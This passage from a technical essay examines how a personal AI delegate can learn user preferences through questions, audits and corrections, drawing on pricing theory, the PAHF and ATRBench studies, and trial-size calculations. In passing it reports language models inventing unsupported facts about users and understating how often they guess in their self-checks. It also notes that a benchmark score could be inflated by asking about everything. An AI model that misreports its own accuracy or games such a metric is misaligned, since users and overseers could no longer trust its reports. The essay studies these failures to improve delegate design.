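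This is a frozen misreading, an early error in the user model that persists because the delegate no longer gathers evidence that could correct it. Asking more questions at the start makes such errors rarer but doesn't rule them out. A delegate that keeps asking until one reply leads by three asks this user about eight questions on average and still settles on accepting everything 23% of the time.

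### Incomplete learning

Economists met this problem in the study of pricing. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts Rothschild's 1974 finding that a seller who follows an optimal policy, choosing from a finite set of prices, is not in general certain to discover the true demand for a product. An early misreading can therefore persist because of bad luck as well as bad planning.

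Harrison and colleagues give a clear example of the trap. A seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At price *p*, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9*p* under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3*p* under the second. At a price of 1, this probability is one half under both curves, so the seller can't learn from sales at that price which curve is correct. A seller who thinks the second curve is twice as likely as the first maximises expected revenue by charging exactly 1, and so never updates that belief, however many customers arrive. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so the seller permanently loses 8% of revenue if the first is correct and 6% if the second is.

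When a user is silent, every decision the delegate makes alone is like a sale at that price, because the user stays silent whether the decision was right or wrong. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes an even closer parallel, a retail agent that bids for online advertising and can learn nothing more about clicks once its plan sets the bid to zero. A single positive bid lets the agent start learning again, as a single question would for the delegate.

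Pricing researchers fix the problem by having the seller experiment deliberately. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, show that a seller that varies its prices enough can limit its total loss over *T* periods to the order of √T, the best growth rate possible in their main setting. In one policy they describe, by Broder and Rusmevichientong, the seller charges experimental prices at the start of each sales cycle and makes the cycles progressively longer, so the experiments become rarer but never stop. A delegate can schedule its questions the same way.

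### When the delegate sees only some outcomes

A delegate that asks only when in doubt also misjudges its own accuracy. Suppose it handles 100 invitations. It asks the user about 20 doubtful ones and decides the other 80 alone, of which 60 are lunches and 20 are evening events. It gets every lunch right and 12 of the evening events wrong. Its records contain the user's answers only for the 20 doubtful invitations, so they reveal none of those 12 errors. If it counts silence as success, it will report 100% accuracy on the 80 decisions when the true figure is 85%.

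This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for cases that an earlier decision selected. It can make a history of decisions reinforce itself. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model someone who accepts or rejects a series of opportunities. Each acceptance gives that person more precise information for the next decision, while a rejection returns their information to a baseline level.

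The errors that survive depend on which outcomes the delegate sees. Denrell and March (2001) described one example in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and named it the hot stove effect. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, so they discover when they have overrated an option but seldom when they have underrated one. This biases them against options that look worse at first than they are.

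Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias appears even if the learner keeps trying a disappointing option, but less often. In his example, the payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. On average, the ten extra trials shrink a first average of +1 to 1/6, while the single extra trial shrinks a first average of −1 only to −2/3. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average. Learners who allow correctly for sample size are right on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs follow bell curves, most of them still underestimate the option.

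This suggests that a delegate's most persistent misreadings will be about things it has stopped doing. Suppose users complain about half of their unwanted acceptances and never learn of the events the delegate declined. If the delegate accepts everything for the user who would accept 40% of invitations, it is wrong 60% of the time, but the user complains about three in ten invitations and the delegate could recover. If it declines everything for a user who would accept 60% but whose first reply was "decline", it is wrong just as often and receives no complaints.

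Denrell and March note that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but also means persisting longer with options that really are poor. A delegate that ignored the first few bad evenings would send its user to more of them. It can usually guard against the bias just as well, with less trouble for the user, by asking.

More experience doesn't always correct a misreading. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a stable false belief that survives extensive experience a "learning trap", and they study a kind that arises from selective attention. Suppose a user dislikes evening events only when they include a sales pitch, and the first two did. If the delegate records the hour but not the pitch, it will start declining all evening events, including those without a pitch, which could have shown whether the user objected to the hour or the pitch.

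In Rich and Gureckis's experiments, people reliably fell into such a trap, even after changes the researchers expected to help. A later study, *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task containing a learning trap and learned its true structure better. Exploring can lead to greater losses in such a task, so adults may have been unwilling to accept those losses for information they didn't know they lacked.

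### Notes that go beyond the user's words

So far the delegate has recorded each reply correctly but inferred too much from it. A delegate that uses a language model to write its notes can also introduce an error when it stores a reply. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often models make claims about a user that the evidence doesn't support. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model judged whether each of the 143,616 resulting claims was supported, and it agreed with a human annotator on 95% of a sample of 400.

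Every model made unsupported claims, at rates from 35% to 49%. The rate was 59% on tasks that invite invention, such as describing someone's apartment from a job and two hobbies. It was still 27% on concrete tasks such as choosing a gift, which are closer to a delegate's work. An unsupported claim may be true, so these figures measure guessing, not error. The danger is that a delegate will store a guess in the same form as something the user said.

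A smaller test followed the models' notes through eight rounds of conversation. Nine of the 12 models kept adding inferred attributes at a steady rate, and the five that added them fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of them. Two other models replaced most of their notes. The test used only two invented people, and its prompt told the models to preserve earlier attributes, so it shows that inferred attributes can accumulate but not how often they would in a real product.

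Asking a model to check its own notes helps somewhat. Within one model, the claims it marked as doubtful were more likely to be unsupported. But comparing models by their own reports was misleading. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 48.7% that way. Across all 12 models, those that reported less guessing tended to guess more, although this pattern is uncertain with so few models.

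A true note can also cause errors if the delegate applies it in the wrong place. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two recent benchmarks that test for this. OP-Bench covers irrelevant personalisation, repetition and flattery, and PersistBench covers memories that leak from one area of life into another or make the model too ready to agree. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant preferences in memory often distort how models understand a request. Having the model reason about which memories mattered to the request fixed 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant.

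In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped the stored notes by area of life instead of presenting them as one long list. Across seven models on PersistBench, their best format reduced leakage by 8.8% on average without making the answers less useful. The gain is small, but grouping takes almost no effort and leaves the notes unchanged.

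### Users who adapt to the delegate

Users can make a misreading look correct by adjusting to it. Suppose the delegate has accepted ten evening events for a user who would have chosen four. The events are in the calendar and the hosts expect a guest, so the user goes to seven. If the delegate counts attendance as approval, its estimate of the acceptance rate rises from 67% to 69% after ten more observations, even though its own default produced most of that evidence.

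A user may stop changing the window seats the delegate books only because changing them is a nuisance, and the delegate may mistake this for a preference. The delegate should therefore record what it had already done when the user acted. Attendance at an event the user chose is much better evidence of what the user likes than attendance at one the delegate had accepted. "Would you like to go to this?" is also a better question than "I've accepted this, is that all right?", because the user can say no without undoing anything.

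### Why doubt alone can't trigger the right question

A natural design is to ask when unsure and store the answer. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, explain why this can't correct confident errors. Their framework, PAHF, comes mainly from Meta and runs through a loop of three steps:

1. **Question.** The agent searches its notes about the user. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks for clarification and stores the reply.
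2. **Action.** It acts on the request, its notes and any reply.
3. **Correction.** If the user says the action was wrong, a language model checks whether the complaint contains personal information. The agent then rewrites the most similar note or, if none is close enough, adds a new one.

In one illustration, a user named Kate says that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy and wants tea, but the agent finds the note about Coke, sees no ambiguity and brings her Coke. The agent finds out that the note was too general only when she complains.

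Liang and colleagues state the point formally for preferences that change. Suppose the agent never regards a request as ambiguous, so it never asks, and the user switches from one option to another at some unknown point in a series of decisions. If the agent also ignores corrections, its observations don't depend on when the switch happened, so its choices can't either. Averaged over all possible switch times, at least about a quarter of those choices are wrong. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most one mistake per switch.

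The proof covers only changed preferences, but Liang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to notes that are too general, as in Kate's case. That reasoning applies equally to a note that was wrong from the start, because the agent is as confident as it would be with a correct note and so doesn't ask.

Questions solve a different problem, which is missing information. A second result says that if a share γ of decisions is ambiguous, an agent that never asks makes errors in proportion to γ*T*. Asking *k* well-chosen questions with *m* possible answers each reduces the chance of error on an ambiguous decision to at most 1/*m*^*k*. With both kinds of feedback and at most *K* switches, the expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

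**K + γ × T / m^k**

For 1,000 decisions, of which 20% are ambiguous, two four-way questions each time and three switches, this comes to 3 + 200/16 = 15.5.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The user must answer truthfully and without error, and each question must divide the possibilities evenly. Above all, the user must report every mistake, and each report must reveal the right action. If the user reports only a share *q* of mistakes, a note that is always wrong causes 1/*q* mistakes on average before the first report. That is two if the user reports half of them and ten if the user reports one in ten, and if the user reports none, the misreading stays.

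### What the PAHF experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested the framework with simulated users in two settings. In the household setting, a robot fetched or put away objects for 40 users whose preferences depended on circumstances such as drowsiness. In the shopping setting, an agent bought products for 20 users, or bought nothing if no product suited them. The agents learned from feedback, then took a test without it. The researchers then changed every user's preferences, let the agents learn again and retested them. The table shows the percentage of tasks each GPT-4o agent completed correctly.

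| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household setting, the agent that relied on questions alone did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It rarely asked questions during the second round of learning, although it was often wrong, because its notes seemed unambiguous. With a newer model, GPT-4.1, the questions-only agent again did worse, scoring 35.1 compared with 44.8 for the agent with no memory.

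The shopping results fit this account less neatly. With questions alone, the agent scored 56.0 after the change, more than twice the score without memory. Each purchase depended on several product features, and the agent could ask only one question per task, so it may still have had gaps in its knowledge to ask about.

Once agents could use corrections, questions added only half a point in the household test after the change, well within the margin of error. Questions were more useful at the beginning, when they prevented many first mistakes.

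The experiment was hard on the agents because the researchers reversed the household users' preferences all at once, but it also helped them because the simulated users corrected their errors throughout the learning rounds. The corrections-only agent would have nothing to learn from a user who stayed silent. A delegate therefore needs a way to find its confident errors without waiting for the user to complain.

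### Storing beliefs so that they can be corrected

The delegate's records should preserve where each belief came from. For the Thursday invitation, a useful record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Belief | May accept evening events hosted by people in the trade |
| Evidence | One acceptance out of one |
| Source | The user's reply to a direct question |
| Exact words | "Yes, it's been years since I saw her" |
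| Context | Former colleague, Thursday, quiet week |
| Later decisions based on it | 12 |
| Checks since then | None |

The exact words suggest that the user wanted to see this particular host and may not care for evening events at all. The note "likes evening events" would have lost that clue. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user named Avery asks for herbal tea as a favourite drink, and the agent later retrieves a note about a favourite "morning" drink, though the printed exchange doesn't mention the time of day. "Morning" may have come from another conversation that the program merged into the same note, but nobody can tell without a record of sources.

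The delegate should keep one-off answers separate from rules. If it turns the user's first reply into the rule "accepts evening events" and treats it as certain, further questions have an expected value of zero, because no reply could lower that certainty. If it instead records one acceptance out of one invitation, a single refusal lowers the estimated acceptance rate to one half, and another question is worth asking as long as at least two more invitations will follow. A reply should become a rule only when the user states it as one or when replies from varied situations support it. Generalising too soon caused some of the Electric Elves errors.

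### Audit questions

Careful records make correction possible, but the delegate still needs new evidence. It can get this by asking audit questions about randomly chosen cases it would otherwise have decided alone. The randomness matters because a delegate that picked the cases itself would pick those it already doubted. The original BusyBody's random prompts are a precedent, because they also covered moments when a later version would have been confident.

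If a rule fails in a share *f* of cases, the chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table gives the number of audits needed for a 95% chance.

| Share of cases where the rule fails | Audits needed | Decisions needed if the delegate audits 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 40 |
| 20% | 14 | 140 |
| 10% | 29 | 290 |
| 5% | 59 | 590 |

Fourteen audits are therefore enough to expose a rule that fails one time in five. A rule that fails one time in twenty would pass all 14 almost half the time, so a clean result rules out only higher failure rates. A rule that fails an audit may still be worth keeping. If the user accepts 80% of some kind of event, accepting all of them may still be the best simple policy, and a failure is a good time to ask what made that event different.

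The delegate should record the audit rate for each kind of decision and use it to weight the results. Suppose it makes 80 decisions about lunches and audits 10% of them, finding one error in eight audits. It also makes 20 decisions about evening events and audits half, finding six errors in ten. Together, 7 of 18 audits found errors, which suggests an error rate of 39%. But evening events make up most of the audits and only a fifth of the decisions. Each error should count for as many decisions as its audit represents, which is 1 divided by the audit rate:

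**Estimated errors = 1 / 0.1 + 6 / 0.5 = 10 + 12 = 22**

The estimated error rate is therefore 22%, but this is rough because a single error among the lunches counts as ten. If the audits had found none, the estimate would be 12%, and with two it would be 32%. Replies to ordinary questions don't belong in this calculation because the delegate asked those questions when it was in doubt.

### What audits are worth

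The delegate will usually calculate that an audit isn't worthwhile, because its user model already predicts the answer with high confidence. Whether an audit is in fact worthwhile depends on the chance that the model is wrong in a way its own probabilities don't reflect. The delegate's provider can estimate that chance from audits across many users.

Suppose a delegate's model of its user contains three misreadings. Each will cause 50 errors over the next 1,000 decisions unless an audit exposes one of those errors, which is enough for the delegate to correct the note behind it. Each error subtracts 1 from the delegate's total value, and each audit subtracts 0.15 for the question it asks the user.

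| Share of decisions audited | Total question cost | Expected errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 117 | 119 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 53 | 60 |
| 10% | 15 | 27 | 42 |
| 15% | 22.5 | 17 | 39.5 |
| 20% | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| 50% | 75 | 3 | 78 |

A rate near 15% is best here, and anything from 10% to 20% does nearly as well. As long as there is time to find the misreadings, a simple formula gives about the same answer. If the delegate audits a share *r* of decisions, each misreading causes about 1/*r* errors before an audit catches one. With *M* misreadings, a loss of *L* per error, *N* decisions and a question cost of *C*, the total loss is about *r* × *N* × *C* + *M* × *L* / *r*, which is smallest when

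**r = √(M × L / (N × C))**

The formula doesn't include how often a misreading causes errors, because a misreading that rarely causes them takes longer to find but does less harm in the meantime.

In practice, the best rate will often be lower. At 15%, the user would answer 150 audits in 1,000 decisions, on top of ordinary questions, and fatigue would make each audit more of a burden. If that burden were 0.6 per audit, the best rate would be about 7%. The delegate also doesn't know *M*. It can start with an estimate based on other users, lower the rate as audits find no errors, and raise it again after an error. It shouldn't lower the rate to zero while it is still making decisions, because any remaining misreading would again go uncorrected. It can skip audits for low-stakes decisions.

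### Reopening a belief after a contradiction

When an audit or a complaint contradicts a belief, the delegate should treat the belief as uncertain and resume its ordinary questions. PAHF instead rewrites the note at once. This works well in its experiments, where corrections are reliable, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't handle mistaken feedback. A user's hasty answer could erase a correct note. It is safer to keep both the old and new replies, with their dates and circumstances, and to lower the delegate's confidence until further evidence resolves the conflict.

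An old answer may also be right in some circumstances and wrong in others. Kapoor and Horvitz (2012), in *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning*, give BusyBody a way to deal with this. The program keeps the five most recent situations as a picture of current conditions and estimates how much its errors would cost in them. For each old answer, it then calculates:

**Value of forgetting = expected cost of errors with the answer − expected cost without it**

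If the value is positive, the program removes the answer from the data it learns from but stores it. It applies the reverse calculation to the stored answers and restores any that would now reduce the expected cost. It can do this without asking the user again.

As in their earlier test, Kapoor and Horvitz replayed two weeks of a manager's and a developer's activity. Each wrong prediction and each question cost $2 if the person was actually busy and $1 if they were free. The total includes the cost of both errors and questions.

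| Method | Manager: questions | Manager: total cost | Manager: accuracy | Developer: questions | Developer: total cost | Developer: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of probing, with forgetting and recall | 35 | $172 | 68.29% | 12 | $34 | 85.59% |
| Value of probing only | 109 | $316 | 66.19% | 39 | $77 | 89.01% |
| When the prediction was uncertain | 258 | $531 | 63.26% | 55 | $127 | 78.67% |

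Forgetting and recall cut the number of questions by about two thirds for both people. Accuracy rose slightly for the manager but fell for the developer, so the gain is mostly fewer interruptions. The size of the saving is a rough estimate because the study included only two people and used costs that the researchers chose.

A delegate could use this method to set aside a first reply that came from an unusual week. But the method won't reliably find a frozen misreading, because the program lacks the true answers for recent situations and uses its own predictions instead. If an early answer has made the model confidently wrong, the model also predicts few errors, and removing that answer may appear to increase them. Audit replies would supply the missing independent evidence.

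### Letting users read and edit the profile

Users can correct some misreadings themselves if they can see what the delegate believes. A complete profile might contain hundreds of entries, too many for anyone to read, so the delegate should list first the ones where an error would do the most harm. After one "accept" and with 50 invitations to come, the belief about evening events has an expected regret of 4.2, so it should go near the top. If a belief about coffee has a 2% chance of being wrong, and an error would lose 0.1 on each of 40 orders, its expected loss is 0.08 and it can go near the bottom. Each entry should show its evidence, for example "You may enjoy evening events (based on one reply in March)", so that the user can see when a belief has little support.

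A user's edit is new evidence, but it isn't conclusive. If the user replaces this entry with "I never go out on weeknights", the delegate should follow that instruction immediately, because the user is entitled to give it. But people sometimes break their own rules, so the delegate should store the edit as a stated rule, keep the earlier reply beside it, and include weeknight invitations in its audits.

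## Measuring whether the questions paid off

A provider needs to know whether its delegate's questions improve later decisions, and the delegate's ordinary records can't fully show this. A question about airline seats asked in March may not bring its first benefit until June. The records also don't show what would have come of a question the delegate didn't ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which studies agents with a limited budget for interrupting the user, rates only the questions that reach the user. It acknowledges that its ratings therefore leave out questions the agent should have asked.

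The cause of a poor result is also hard to find. A delegate that books the wrong seat may never have asked about seats, may have lost the answer, or may have failed to apply it. A single score for the whole process wouldn't show which stage to fix. Suppose a delegate asks about 20% of the preferences that matter, keeps 95% of the answers and applies 80% of those it keeps. Its questions improve 15% of the decisions they could have improved. Perfect storage would raise this to only 16%, while asking about 40% of the preferences that matter would raise it to 30%.

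### ATRBench

Wu and colleagues built ATRBench, the benchmark in *Ask Now, Use Later*, to measure these stages separately. It has 20 invented users with 284 standing rules between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The users never volunteer their rules. Each rule also goes against what a helpful agent would otherwise do, so an agent is unlikely to follow it by luck.

The test has three parts:

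1. **Learning sessions.** The agent handles everyday tasks while the user, played by GPT-5.4, is present. There are two such sessions for every rule. The tasks don't require the rules, but the agent may ask about lasting preferences. One language model detects such questions and another looks for a matching rule. If there is a match, the program puts the rule into the user's reply. Otherwise, the user claims to have no strong preference.
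2. **Storage.** Every agent receives the transcripts of all its earlier sessions, so differences between agents don't come from different memory systems.
3. **Test sessions.** The user is absent, and the right action depends on one hidden rule. A program checks only the agent's first relevant decision, because an absent user couldn't correct a mistake.

To make sure the tests depended on the rules, Wu and colleagues kept only tests that a simulated agent usually passed with the rule and usually failed without it.

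The benchmark measures asking by how many questions about lasting preferences the agent asks per learning session. It measures acquisition by the share of those questions that match a rule and the share of all rules that the agent finds. Application is the share of acquired rules that the agent follows in the test sessions.

Wu and colleagues tested eight models under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of test sessions each model passed.

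| Model | No instruction to ask | Told it may ask | Told to ask once per session | Given the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 15.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 93.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 82.5 |
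| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 93.0 |

Without an instruction to ask, the agents passed 15.0–23.7% of the test sessions, compared with 82.5–96.7% when they had the rule. Prompting closed at most 15.5% of that gap (for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). When Wu and colleagues repeated the whole test three times with two of the models, the gap was at least 62.7 percentage points every time.

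The agents failed mostly at finding the hidden rules, rather than at storing or applying them. When told they could ask questions, six of the eight models asked at most one every seven sessions. When told to ask once per session, seven complied, but only 6.0–10.4% of their questions matched a hidden rule. Under that instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 asked the average user about 29 questions and found about two of 14 rules. Agents usually followed the rules they found. The four models that found more than a handful when told they could ask followed 78–100% of them.

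The hit rate is low partly because each of the benchmark's users has about 14 rules and claims no preference about anything else. A real user could have given useful answers to many of the questions that missed.

The program also missed some genuine matches. Wu and colleagues checked 100 questions it had counted as hits and 100 it had counted as misses, and found 10 errors among the hits and 4 among the misses. The full test produced 479 hits and 4,359 misses, so a 4% error rate among the misses means about 174 overlooked matches. Applying both error rates to the full test raises the hit rate from 9.9% to about 12.5%. In the roughly 174 overlooked cases, the simulated user also denied having a preference that it did have. The correction is rough because the estimate of overlooked matches is based on only four errors, and the corrected hit rate is still low.

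One of the researchers also checked 100 of the rules by hand. In three cases an agent could pass the test without the rule, and in eight the rule didn't narrow the choice to one right action. In another check, the learning tasks for 19 rules contained repeated choices that hinted at the user's preference. These flaws would tend to make the gap look smaller than it is.

ATRBench separately reports how many questions an agent asks and doesn't penalize questions in the main score. An agent could therefore improve its score by asking about everything, which would be a poor way to treat a real user.

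There appear to be no published ATRBench results for newer models as of early October 2026. A newer benchmark of phone agents, *iPrefBench* (2026), separates details an agent can infer from the user's history from those only the user can provide. By default, no agent obtained more than 44.3% of the details only the user could provide. These details concerned the current task, where the reason to ask is much easier to see than in ATRBench.

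### Which policies to compare

Someone building a delegate can run a more complete test by giving the same simulated users to six policies.

| Policy | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Ask nothing | Shows whether questions help at all |
| Ask everything | Shows how much the answers could improve decisions, and the burden of getting them all |
| Value the current task only | Shows what the delegate gains by counting reuse |
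| Value reuse | The policy under test |
| Ask random questions at equal cost | Shows whether the choice of questions matters |
| Oracle | Shows how much room for improvement remains |

The policies being compared should use the same language model, storage and decision procedure, and have the same opportunities to ask. Wang and colleagues capped the random policy's total penalty for asking each simulated user at the total their own method had incurred with that user. Random questions under this cap left users slightly worse off than no questions, with a net utility of 6.234 compared with 6.289. The benefit of their method therefore came from its choice of questions.

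An oracle that is given the user's preferences may not be a true upper limit. In *MultiSessionCollab*, a benchmark of agents that help the same user over 20 sessions (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), agents with direct access to the preferences sometimes did worse than agents that had to learn them. The notes kept by the learning agents also recorded when a preference applied and how to satisfy it. An oracle for a delegate should therefore be given the circumstances in which each preference applies, such as "aisle seat, except on overnight flights".

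### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because a policy can do well on most of them for the wrong reason.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Net utility | Value of all decisions minus all question costs | It depends on the assumed question cost |
| Questions never used | Share of questions whose answers improved no decision | A delegate that asks only one safe question scores well |
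| Valuable preferences missed | Share of unknown preferences worth more than their question cost that the delegate never learned | A delegate that asks everything scores perfectly |
| Later errors | Wrong decisions after the first few weeks, estimated with audit questions | It ignores the burden on the user |
| Users who restrict or leave | Share who mute questions, lower the budget or stop using the delegate | Some would have done so anyway |

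In ActiveWebPref, an agent that asked about everything missed no valuable preferences, but 73% of its questions brought no benefit within ten tasks. A question that has not helped after ten tasks may still help by the twentieth, so the share of unhelpful questions is meaningful only when reported with the number of tasks.

A delegate can choose its questions well and still miss some valuable preferences, because this measure values each preference on its own, and one answer can make another unnecessary. Among users with preferences worth asking about only if the answers would be reused, current-task valuation missed 46% of all valuable preferences over 20 tasks, and Active Preference Acquisition missed 15%. The oracle missed 17% but had the highest net utility of the three.

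The average gain must include users who stop using the delegate. Suppose 30 of 100 users abandon a delegate that asks everything, and the other 70 gain 3.0 each. A more selective delegate loses only 5 of 100 users, and the other 95 gain 2.5 each. Among the users who remain, the first delegate has the higher average, 3.0 to 2.5. But if users who leave gain nothing, the selective delegate is better, with an average of about 2.4 across all 100 users, compared with 2.1 for the first.

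A builder who doesn't know how much a question burdens the user can report the burden at which two policies are equally good. If one policy asks five more questions than another and prevents two more errors, it is better as long as a question burdens the user less than 0.4 times as much as an error does. Readers can then judge whether questions are likely to stay below that threshold for their own users.

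### What simulated users leave out

With simulated users, researchers can easily run these comparisons and see exactly what would have happened if the delegate had asked a question it skipped. But simulated users behave much more simply than people do. In ActiveWebPref, the user gives an exact answer to each permitted question and reveals nothing else. In ATRBench, each rule stays fixed and each test has one correct action. These simplifications bias the results in different directions.

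| What real users do | Example | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer vaguely | "Depends on the flight" | Questions look more useful than they are |
| Get tired of questions | A careless reply to the fourth question that day | Policies that ask a lot look better |
| Change their minds | Switching to aisle seats after an operation | Old answers look more useful than they are |
| Hold rules that conflict | Avoiding crowds, but never missing a sister's party | Applying an answer looks easier than it is |
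| Volunteer preferences | Complaining about a middle seat | Asking looks more necessary than it is |
| Say more than the question requires | "Aisle, because of my knee" | Questions look less useful than they are |

These effects can change a decision. If three answers in ten are too vague to use, the average gain from a question falls by 30%, and the seat question needs more than 4.3 later flights to justify it, up from 3. A conflict between rules can also make a truthful answer harmful. A delegate that has learned to avoid crowded events might decline the sister's party while the user is away, and do worse than one that never asked about crowds.

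Mehri and colleagues left coding out of their simulated tests because the language model playing the user struggled to behave as expected on complex tasks. They also note that real users can reveal preferences through their behaviour and can often learn something from a reply they dislike. Their simulated users refused to make progress after such replies, so the tests may overstate how important learning a preference is for real users.

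A builder can test some of these effects by making the simulated users less cooperative. For example, the users could give vague answers 20% of the time, change one preference every ten tasks and answer less carefully after several questions in a day. If the policy that did best with the original simulated users still does best under all these conditions, the result is more likely to hold for people. Wang and colleagues report no test of this kind.

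### Studies with real users over several sessions

Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people, which took each participant about an hour and a half. The participants completed three sessions with an ordinary agent and three with an agent that kept notes about their preferences. Some worked only on coding, while others did a mix of writing, mathematics and coding. The table shows the median number of turns per conversation.

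| Tasks and agent | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 8 | 6 |
| Coding, without memory | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed, with memory | 6 | 4 |
| Mixed, without memory | 8 | 8 |

Conversations became shorter with memory, and participants' ratings of the agent improved. But in the mixed tasks, the agent with memory already had conversations two turns shorter in the first session, when it had no earlier sessions to draw on. That difference probably came from chance or from the tasks, and it is as large as the later improvement. Participants also found the personalisation less effective when the kind of task changed, which is a concern for a delegate meant to use one answer in many areas.

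The study tested how well agents stored and applied preferences, but not how they chose questions. Participants adopted a set of preferences for the experiment and made sure the agents followed them, so the agents didn't have to discover what the participants really wanted.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) trained a proactive assistant on conversations with simulated people, then tested it with real ones. In one of its two studies, 34 participants preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. The participants often cared about the same general things but wanted opposite behaviour, so data from other users can suggest what to ask about without supplying the answer.

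*Tailored to you* (2026) comes closer to testing the value of asking questions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to seek relationship advice on five consecutive days from a chatbot that had no personal information, one that built up memories from the conversations, or one that began with their answers to an intake survey. A delegate's provider could use the same design to compare asking users questions at the start with learning about them through conversation.

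None of these studies compares different ways of choosing questions over months of delegated work. The closest precedent is the two-week BusyBody field study with 37 people, which tested several policies but only one question.

### How large a field trial must be

ActiveWebPref gives a rough idea of how many users a trial would need. Over ten tasks, the reuse policy beat current-task valuation by 0.091, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.174 for 180 simulated users. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level. The calculation goes as follows:

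1. The interval is 0.155 wide. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.040.
2. Multiplying the standard error by √180 gives the standard deviation of the difference between the two policies for a single user, which is about 0.53.
3. The required number of users is

**n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.53 / 0.091)² ≈ 270**

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

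This number applies only if every user experiences both policies from the same starting point. This is possible with simulated users, because the program can reset everything and repeat the same ten tasks. Comparing each user with themselves cancels out differences between users, such as some having tasks that are easy to get right under any policy.

A real user can't start again. If a person used one policy for a month and then the other, the provider could erase the delegate's notes, but the tasks would be different and the user would remember the earlier questions. Giving each person one policy avoids this problem, but differences between people no longer cancel out. In ActiveWebPref, net utility varied between users with a standard deviation of about 0.87 under the reuse policy and 0.92 under current-task valuation. The number needed in each group is then

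**n = 2.8² × (0.87² + 0.92²) / 0.091² ≈ 1,500**

That makes about 3,000 people in total, eleven times as many as in the paired comparison. Even that many may be too few, because real users probably vary more than simulated ones and the true difference could be smaller than 0.091.

A baseline period can reduce the number of people a study needs. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) recorded 18 people's ordinary searches for a week, then turned on its suggestions for two more weeks. If people's baseline results correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the baseline cuts the required number by about half, to roughly 770 per group.

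Choosing the right participants could reduce the number of users needed even more. For the 60 simulated users with the most preferences that only reuse could justify asking about, the advantage over 20 tasks was 1.296, and the same calculation gives a requirement of only about 20 paired users. A trial could recruit people who travel or schedule meetings constantly, although its result would then apply only to people like them. Running the trial for longer helps less. For the original 180 users, going from 10 to 20 tasks nearly doubles the advantage but also makes it more variable, so the number of paired users needed falls only from about 270 to 235.

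A practical trial could proceed as follows:

1. Recruit people with frequent, recurring tasks and record two weeks in which the delegate asks only what it needs for the current task.
2. Randomly assign each person to current-task valuation or reuse valuation for about three months, long enough for many answers to be useful several times.
3. Use the same model, storage and permissions in both groups, and send audit questions at the same rate.
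4. Record every question, answer and later use, along with muted prompts, lowered budgets and departures.
5. At the end, ask participants about the preferences the delegate never learned, and estimate which answers would have changed its decisions.
6. Compare everyone assigned to each policy, including those who left.

Many users could stop using the delegate. In *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025), three of seven participants stopped using a chatbot on their own phones after the first day of a five-day pilot. Seven people are too few to give a reliable rate, but a provider should follow up with users who leave early to find out whether they left because of the questions.

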